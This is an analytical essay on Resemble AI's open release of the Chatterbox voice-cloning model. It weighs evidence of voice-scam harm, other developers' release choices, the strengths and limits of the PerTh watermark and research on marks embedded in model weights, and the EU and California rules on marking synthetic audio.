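Some developers want stricter terms. *StyleStream 2.0* (2026) describes a system that changes the style of a voice in real time, and a plan to release its weights under a licence that prohibits impersonation and other malicious uses. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a published cloning model and urges people to consider watermarks, consent checks and deployment limits before they put the model into products. This advice is more specific than Resemble AI's one line, but users can ignore it.

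The obvious reply is that a licence banning impersonation would not deter someone already prepared to commit fraud, which is illegal whatever the software's terms. The ban would mainly affect businesses that operate openly, such as an app that advertises celebrity voices. Resemble AI could threaten such a business with legal action under a stricter licence, but it gave up that option by choosing the MIT licence.

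Existing law is also a weaker deterrent than the reply assumes. Brookman told senators that fraud persists because enforcement is limited. The FTC had 1,221 staff in 2025, down from 1,746 in 1979, although the economy had nearly tripled. He wants toolmakers to bear some responsibility, and cites the agency's successful case against QChex, a company that let customers create cheques on any bank account without verifying that the account was theirs. In his view, companies should take cost-effective precautions, and more when a product is especially open to abuse, but should not be liable for every crime a customer commits.

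Regulators can apply that standard more easily to a hosted service. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), written by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to act against Speechify. The students found that the service now displayed a script for the speaker to read but accepted any words. They cloned Joe Biden's voice from one of his speeches and used it to repeat the 2024 robocall that had told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. If regulators ordered Speechify to fix its script check, the change would apply to every customer, whereas an equivalent order to Resemble AI would change only future official downloads of Chatterbox.

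### What is known about the harm

Accounts from scam targets illustrate the danger. One Consumer Reports member told the organisation about a grandfather who had "no doubt" that the caller asking for money was his grandchild, and who held back only because he reasoned that the family would have told him about a real emergency. Another member, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, was deceived by a caller posing as a nephew. Neither could prove that software had produced the voice. These family-emergency scams are older than AI, but in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Rahul Sood of the fraud-detection company Pindrop said that their pace and believability had "fundamentally changed".

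Official figures show large losses to impersonation scams but do not separate out those that used cloned voices. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to FTC data cited by the Consumer Federation of America. According to the FBI, reported losses to people impersonating government officials rose from $394 million to almost $798 million in two years. Both totals include scams by email, by text and by callers using their own voices. NBC Miami noted in its report on the 2025 test that there was little research on how often scammers use AI audio.

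Counts of deepfakes have the opposite problem, since they cover AI but mostly not voices. In his August 2026 post, Ahmed cited Resemble AI's own report on the first half of the year, which found at least 15,736 victims across 821 attacks. About one in six attacks involved intimate images made without consent. According to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, researchers compiled the report from 1,760 news reports and linked the attacks to about 3.46 million files, most of them images and video. Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's xAI, accounted for 87% of the files that the researchers could count and trace to a tool.

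This method can undercount or overcount. News outlets rarely report a pensioner losing $5,000 to a cloned voice, but they do cover a flood of images from one famous product. Resemble AI also has an interest in larger numbers, because they help it sell its detection tools for all three formats.

Resemble AI's previous annual figures are also inconsistent. Its *2025 deepfake threat report* puts documented fraud losses at $1.28 billion, but the two parts it lists, $74.9 million for companies and $1.34 billion for consumers, add up to about $1.41 billion. One $700 million incident makes up more than half of the consumer losses.

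Data from IdentifAI, a rival detection company, also suggest that voice is the smaller problem. The company classed 10.5% of 10,000 deepfake incidents between 2020 and 2026 as voice cloning, Biometric Update reported. Another 25.2% were mixed media, some of which may have included cloned speech. However, financial fraud is a more common aim in audio cases. It was the aim of 46% of audio deepfakes, according to *Deepfake Threat Report*, a summary of Resemble AI's 2025 findings.

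In November 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over the alleged theft of more than $129 million from companies around the world, which suggests how costly the worst cases can be. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* reports that the men allegedly used AI-generated voices and images of executives and lawyers to persuade employees to help with a "confidential" transaction. The article does not name any AI tool.

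None of these cases links Chatterbox to a crime, but that is weak evidence that nobody has used it to commit one. The New Hampshire robocall was made with ElevenLabs, a hosted service, and cases like it may be overrepresented in the record because hosted companies keep accounts and logs. Resemble AI has no such records of a fraudster who runs Chatterbox offline. If the watermark remains in the audio, someone could still identify the model, but only if the victim kept a recording and an investigator thought to test it.

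So the fourth premise holds for voice cloning in general. But nobody knows how much of the harm comes from open models or can say what share comes from Chatterbox.

### Does one more open model matter?

Resemble AI's best reply is that substitutes already exist. Free voice-cloning software was already online in February 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported on the misuse of a commercial tool and concluded that paywalls were no obstacle. A year later, OpenAI limited Voice Engine, which cloned a voice from 15 seconds of audio, to selected groups. The Decoder commented that this restriction mattered little, because open and commercial alternatives could already produce convincing clones.

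Other developers have nevertheless withheld part of a release. ByteDance published MegaTTS 3 without the encoder that turns a new recording into the file the model needs to copy a voice. Its project page, *MegaTTS 3*, cites "security issues" and offers ready-made voice files. Researchers who want another voice can submit a clip of up to 24 seconds, and the company promises to publish the file after checking the voice. An outsider later supplied an unofficial encoder, according to *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a page where anyone could upload a clip and clone the voice in it.

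*Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish system whose weights were not published. Users must state that they have the speaker's consent, and higher-quality clones also require a live reading that matches the speaker. The paper acknowledges that instant clones rely only on the user's statement and that the system does not yet watermark its audio.

| Model | What the developer released | Main limit on cloning |
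|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | Access for selected groups | OpenAI chose the users |
| *Alania-2* | No weights | Consent statement; live check for higher-quality clones |
| MegaTTS 3 (ByteDance) | Weights without the voice encoder | An outsider's encoder removed it |
| VibeVoice-TTS (Microsoft) | Code and weights; code later withdrawn | Copies remain |
| *StyleStream 2.0* | Weights planned | Licence ban on impersonation |
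| T5Gemma-TTS | Weights | Advice to users |
| Chatterbox (Resemble AI) | Weights | One-line request; default watermark |

ByteDance's choice delayed open cloning with its model but didn't prevent it. Keeping the whole model private works better for that model, but it doesn't prevent cloning with other models.

The harm that Chatterbox adds depends on what the people who misuse it would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people use it for fraud, and 900 of them would otherwise have found another model that worked as well. Keeping Chatterbox private would then have stopped the other 100. If the other model had been slower or less convincing, some of the 900 might also have failed. Nobody seems to have measured these proportions, and they can't be worked out from Chatterbox's download count.

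Some of Chatterbox's advantages help criminals more than others do. Its licence, which permits commercial use, mostly helps honest companies, because a fraudster can ignore the non-commercial clauses in many rivals' licences. Easy installation, modest hardware needs and support for many languages are useful to criminals and honest users alike.

The weakness of the substitutes argument is that every developer can use it. Each release looks nearly harmless beside the models already available, and then helps make the next one look harmless. Another company could now cite Resemble AI's model as one of the alternatives. One developer's restraint achieves little if the others keep releasing models, so this weakness is a better argument for rules that apply to all developers than for blaming Resemble AI alone.

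The argument also gets stronger as a model ages. When Ahmed left Chatterbox online in August 2026, better open models existed and people had already copied Chatterbox, so taking it down would have achieved little. Its release in 2025 is harder to excuse on these grounds, though several open cloning models were already available then.

DramaBox may be the harder case, because it adds acting directions to voice cloning. One Consumer Reports member described a call in which she heard her daughter "crying hysterically" before a fake police officer took over. A scammer staging such a call would want control over the voice's emotion. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had already written in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that clones could reproduce natural emotion, pauses and breathing. Even so, a model that can follow written acting directions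 probably had fewer free substitutes than one that only reads text aloud.

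## What a watermark can do in a model anyone can modify

PerTh, the inaudible watermark that Chatterbox adds by default, is the main safeguard that stays with a clip after it leaves the user's computer. It can help a listener recognise Chatterbox speech, but only if the person who made the clip left the watermark in.

### How PerTh hides a signal

PerTh relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time. When a voice has a strong peak at one frequency, people can't hear a faint tone a few hertz away. People are also less sensitive to some frequencies than to others, which leaves more room to hide a signal at the frequencies they hear less well.

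*PerTh Multimodal* (Meade, 2026) describes a watermark that uses two neural networks. An encoder adds a faint pattern to the lower frequencies of the finished speech's spectrogram, where louder sounds cover it, and leaves the higher frequencies unchanged. A decoder later checks a clip for the pattern. Because the pattern shares its frequencies with the speech, it is hard to remove without damaging the voice.

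Engineers train the decoder on clean audio and on marked clips with added noise or altered speed, so it learns to find the pattern even in damaged audio. According to Resemble AI's *PerTh Watermarker*, any fragment that contains speech is enough to check for the watermark.

In his 2024 testimony, Ahmed told senators that PerTh embeds "packets of data" in speech. The free version in Chatterbox carries a single bit. Its decoder returns 1 if it finds the mark and 0 if it doesn't, according to Resemble AI's model card for Turbo. Jin confirms that the signal doesn't identify the model version or the customer who used it.

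Even a positive result has more than one explanation, because anyone can use Resemble AI's free library, *Perth*, to add the mark to any audio file, including a genuine recording. If candidates watermarked their real statements, as Ahmed proposed in 2024, a one-bit mark would give the same result for a campaign speech and a Chatterbox clone.

Resemble AI also has a version that carries a 16-bit message, which could identify a customer. Only enterprise customers can get it, according to Resemble AI's *Resemble Watermarker*. The decoder sometimes misreads a bit, so the software accepts a message if at least $k$ of the 16 bits match. If the decoder reads each bit correctly with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of a match is

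$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{16} \binom{16}{j} p^j (1-p)^{16-j}$$

With $p = 0.97$ and $k = 13$, the formula gives a detection rate of 99.9%. In unmarked audio, each bit matches only by chance, so $p = 0.5$ and the chance of a false match is about 1%. Both results agree with the rates Meade publishes, as do the results for $k = 14$ and $k = 15$, so the published rates may come from this formula rather than from a count of real clips. Meade warns that the average accuracy per bit may fall below 80% under some conditions. At 80%, the formula gives a detection rate of 60%.

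### Leaving the mark out

The main objection to the watermark is that Chatterbox adds it after generating the speech, so whoever runs the code can leave it out.

In a June 2025 Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, teraflop asked why the company had bothered with a watermark at all. Another user, jchw, suggested that it was "possibly a sort of CYA gesture", meaning a way to deflect blame, or that it might help developers keep synthetic speech out of their training data. Echelon agreed that it was about avoiding blame and predicted that the press would complain about abuse if the model had no watermark. Nine_k defended the watermark, writing, "A lock needs not be infinitely strong to be useful", and gave the examples of photo software that refuses to open scanned banknotes and colour printers that add tracking dots to every page.

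The two views are compatible, since a company can add a safeguard to protect its reputation and still do some good. But the lock analogy overstates how much protection Chatterbox's watermark provides. Every burglar has to get past the lock, whereas one person can publish an unmarked copy of the model for everyone else. Chatterbox users also receive the code, so they can change it more easily than a printer's owner can rewrite the printer's software. The lock analogy works better for people who misuse the model on impulse, such as a teenager who clones a classmate's voice and never thinks about watermarks. Jchw's point about training data is also good, because people who share synthetic speech seldom have a reason to hide it from AI developers.

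eugenc33, the Hugging Face user who compared the mark to initials carved into a free sandwich, objected on principle. Users should find open software "empowering, not patronizing", eugenc33 wrote, and a company should either trust its own licence or not release the model.

eugenc33 is right that the company's position is awkward. The MIT licence lets users modify the software, yet Resemble AI writes on its Chatterbox page that removing the mark is "explicitly against the intended use". That is a wish, and the licence doesn't enforce it. Still, the mark costs an honest user very little. Nobody can hear it, and because it holds a single bit, it can't reveal who made a clip. The limitation that frustrates an investigator also protects a satirist who wants to stay anonymous.

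Nobody seems to have measured how many users keep the mark. At least one outside developer, SceneWorks, went to some trouble to keep it. Its *perth-implicit* is a converted copy of PerTh that it uses to mark voice clones from its own version of Chatterbox. But not every official way to use Resemble AI's models adds watermarks by default. According to Jin, businesses that used the multilingual model through NVIDIA's packaged version had to ask Resemble AI for a key if they wanted watermarks.

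### What a found or missing mark proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 clips with Chatterbox. Users who keep the default settings make 900, and people who have removed the watermark make the other 100. The decoder finds 99% of the watermarks that are present and never reports one that isn't.

| | Clips | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default users | 900 | 891 | 9 |
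| People who dropped the mark | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 891 | 109 |

The decoder identifies 89% of the clips, which is a good result for a platform that wants to label synthetic speech. But it would catch a smaller share of fraud, because fraudsters have more reason to drop the watermark. If 50 of the 1,000 clips are fraudulent and 40 of those have no watermark, the decoder finds about 10 of the 50. A better decoder would hardly help, since it couldn't detect the other 40 either.

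If the 1,000 clones are mixed with 1,000 genuine recordings, a clip picked at random has a 50% chance of being a clone. Among the 1,109 clips with no mark, 109 are clones, so a missing mark lowers the chance to about 10%. That figure holds only if every clone comes from Chatterbox. If only 100 of the 1,000 do, in the same proportions as before, and the rest come from tools that don't use PerTh, the decoder finds 89 clones and leaves 911 among 1,911 unmarked clips. The chance that an unmarked clip is a clone is then 48%, close to the original 50%. A bank or newsroom that finds no PerTh mark has learned very little and still needs a deepfake detector.

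### How well the mark survives

Resemble AI claims near-100% detection of its watermark on unaltered audio. In the model card, it also claims nearly 100% detection after compression, editing and "common manipulations". Ahmed told senators that the watermark was difficult to remove, but Resemble AI concedes on its product page that no watermark is "unconditionally unremovable".

A watermark is harder to protect against deliberate removal than against ordinary editing. In June 2026, a year after Chatterbox's release, Jin acknowledged that the company had not yet published systematic results on attempts to remove the watermark while keeping the audio usable. Two weeks later Meade, the company's director of machine learning, wrote that four kinds of alteration had "consistently degraded" the original PerTh, and that none of them was unusual. The product page lists some of the same alterations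 among those PerTh survives. The page may describe a newer version or milder changes, but either way it is poor evidence of what the watermark in Chatterbox can survive.

Meade reports that a rebuilt version, PerTh Multimodal, fixes these weaknesses and reaches near-100% accuracy on the company's internal audio tests. Enterprise customers get that version, while the free library has the original. Jin had promised further work on the watermark, including signals for the model version and the customer. That work is now unlikely to reach Chatterbox. In his August announcement, Ahmed left open whether the free code would get updates, but according to a note at the top of Jin's post, the code remains online with "no support, updates, or paid tier".

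Independent research gives some idea of what to expect from PerTh but doesn't show conclusively how strong it is. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 22 audio watermarking schemes and rebuilt nine from public code, not including PerTh. They tested the nine on speech and music with 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, and none withstood every distortion. That is a strict standard, since a watermark can be useful without meeting it. But the tests assumed an attacker who knew nothing about how the mark worked, which is lenient for PerTh because its code is public.

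Wen and colleagues also point out that nobody can patch a watermark in audio already in circulation. If someone finds a reliable way to defeat PerTh, every older clip becomes vulnerable, and a better version would protect only new clips.

Ahmed also told senators in 2024 that PerTh can persist through training, so that a model trained on marked speech produces speech that still carries the mark. In their survey, Wen and colleagues observed this with only one scheme, Timbre. Ahmed's claim is therefore plausible, but it would need the kind of independent testing that he asked senators to set up.

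Whoever checks a clip also has to know which mark to look for. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) explored whether one program could recognise many companies' marks. They applied ten watermarking methods, including PerTh, to speech in 25 languages, building a dataset of about 126,500 hours. They trained their program on six of the methods and tested it on three others. PerTh was in neither group, so the main results don't measure how easily software can detect it.

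The program's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random marked clip above a random unmarked one, was 88% on familiar methods and about 63% on the three unfamiliar methods, which were tested with speech from other languages or accents. Guessing would give 50%. In one of the tests on unfamiliar methods, the program caught 9% of the marked clips. A newsroom therefore still needs a separate decoder for each company's watermark. Jin wrote that Resemble AI was working with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, so that one software library could check several companies' marks.

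### Putting the mark in the weights

Researchers have tried to deal with the main objection by making the mark part of the model. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, start with a trained network that produces sound and freeze its weights. They then train a small add-on that changes the network's output according to a chosen message, along with a decoder that reads the message back. Before release, they merge the add-on into the weights:

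$$W = W_0 + BSA$$

Here $W_0$ is the original weight matrix of one layer, $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices learned in training, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix set by the message. Each 1 bit in the message adds its own learned list of numbers to the diagonal, so different messages produce slightly different weights. The public receives only the sum $W$. The model marks its speech as it generates it, so there is no separate watermarking step to leave out.

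Training a model to watermark its audio can conflict with training it to sound good. When an update that improves the sound would weaken the watermark, Ren and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the update.

In tests on 1,000 short clips with two sound-producing networks, the decoder read 16-bit messages perfectly. Speech quality fell slightly on PESQ, an automatic measure on which higher is better, from 3.25 to 3.21 for one network and from 3.52 to 3.48 for the other. The decoder also read 32-bit messages perfectly, but the scores fell to 3.04 and 3.42. At 64 bits, it was hard to get the training to work at all.

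Ren and colleagues can change the message without retraining, so a developer could in principle give each person who downloads a model a copy with its own number. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 numbers, far fewer than the 17 million downloads Resemble AI claims for its open models. Thirty-two bits allow more than four billion. To know who received each number, the developer would have to require a login, as Resemble AI does for Nano. The number would still identify only the person who first downloaded the copy, and that person might have passed it on.

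The method is not ready to be relied on that heavily. After one ordinary kind of filtering, the decoder did no better than guessing. Ren and colleagues also left for future work the case of an attacker who has the weights and tries to defeat the mark, which anyone who downloads an open model could do. Even so, skipping a watermarking step takes much less skill than altering a network's weights without ruining its speech. P2Mark would strengthen nine_k's lock, but only for future models.

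### What the law asks

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format. Resemble AI's posts from June 2026 give August as the deadline, but the EU then changed the timetable through an amending law, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply from 2 August. The December deadline, which has now passed, applied to the original Chatterbox, Turbo, both multilingual releases and DramaBox.

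The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 50. It is less clear who has to comply when a company publishes a model and other people build products with it. Chatterbox comes with the code that turns text into speech, so regulators could reasonably treat it as a system and Resemble AI as its provider. A business that puts Chatterbox into its own app would probably have a marking duty too. PerTh is machine-readable and on by default, which is a good start, but it is harder to tell whether it is robust enough without published tests of deliberate removal.

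A code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) and describes it as voluntary. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

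According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marking in the weights during training and that terms of service forbid removing watermarks. Chatterbox adds its watermark afterwards, and its licence doesn't forbid removing it. These were only proposals, though, and companies that sign the code follow the final text.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and is more specific. It covers generative AI services with more than one million monthly users that people in California can reach, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Resemble AI can count downloads but not the people who run its models at home, so it is hard to know whether Chatterbox meets that threshold. If it does, the company would fall short on several points:

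| California's requirement | Downloaded Chatterbox |
|---|---|
| Hidden disclosure giving the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier | A yes-or-no signal |
| Disclosure that is very hard to remove, where technically feasible | Users can leave it out |
| Option to add a disclosure that people can notice | None described in the README |
| Free public detection tool | Free decoder, which users have to install |

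The phrase "where technically feasible" could excuse some of this, but research like P2Mark makes it harder to argue that a more durable watermark is impossible.

The act also conflicts with Resemble AI's MIT licence for the model. A provider that learns a licensee has removed the ability to add disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The MIT licence has no revocation clause, and revoking it would not delete anyone's copy.

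From 1 January 2027 the act will also bar websites that host models from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures. National Law Review explains that the rule covers sites where Californians can download source code or model weights, which describes GitHub and Hugging Face. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering changes to several requirements. If lawmakers keep the hosting rule, it could make unmarked copies of Chatterbox harder to find.
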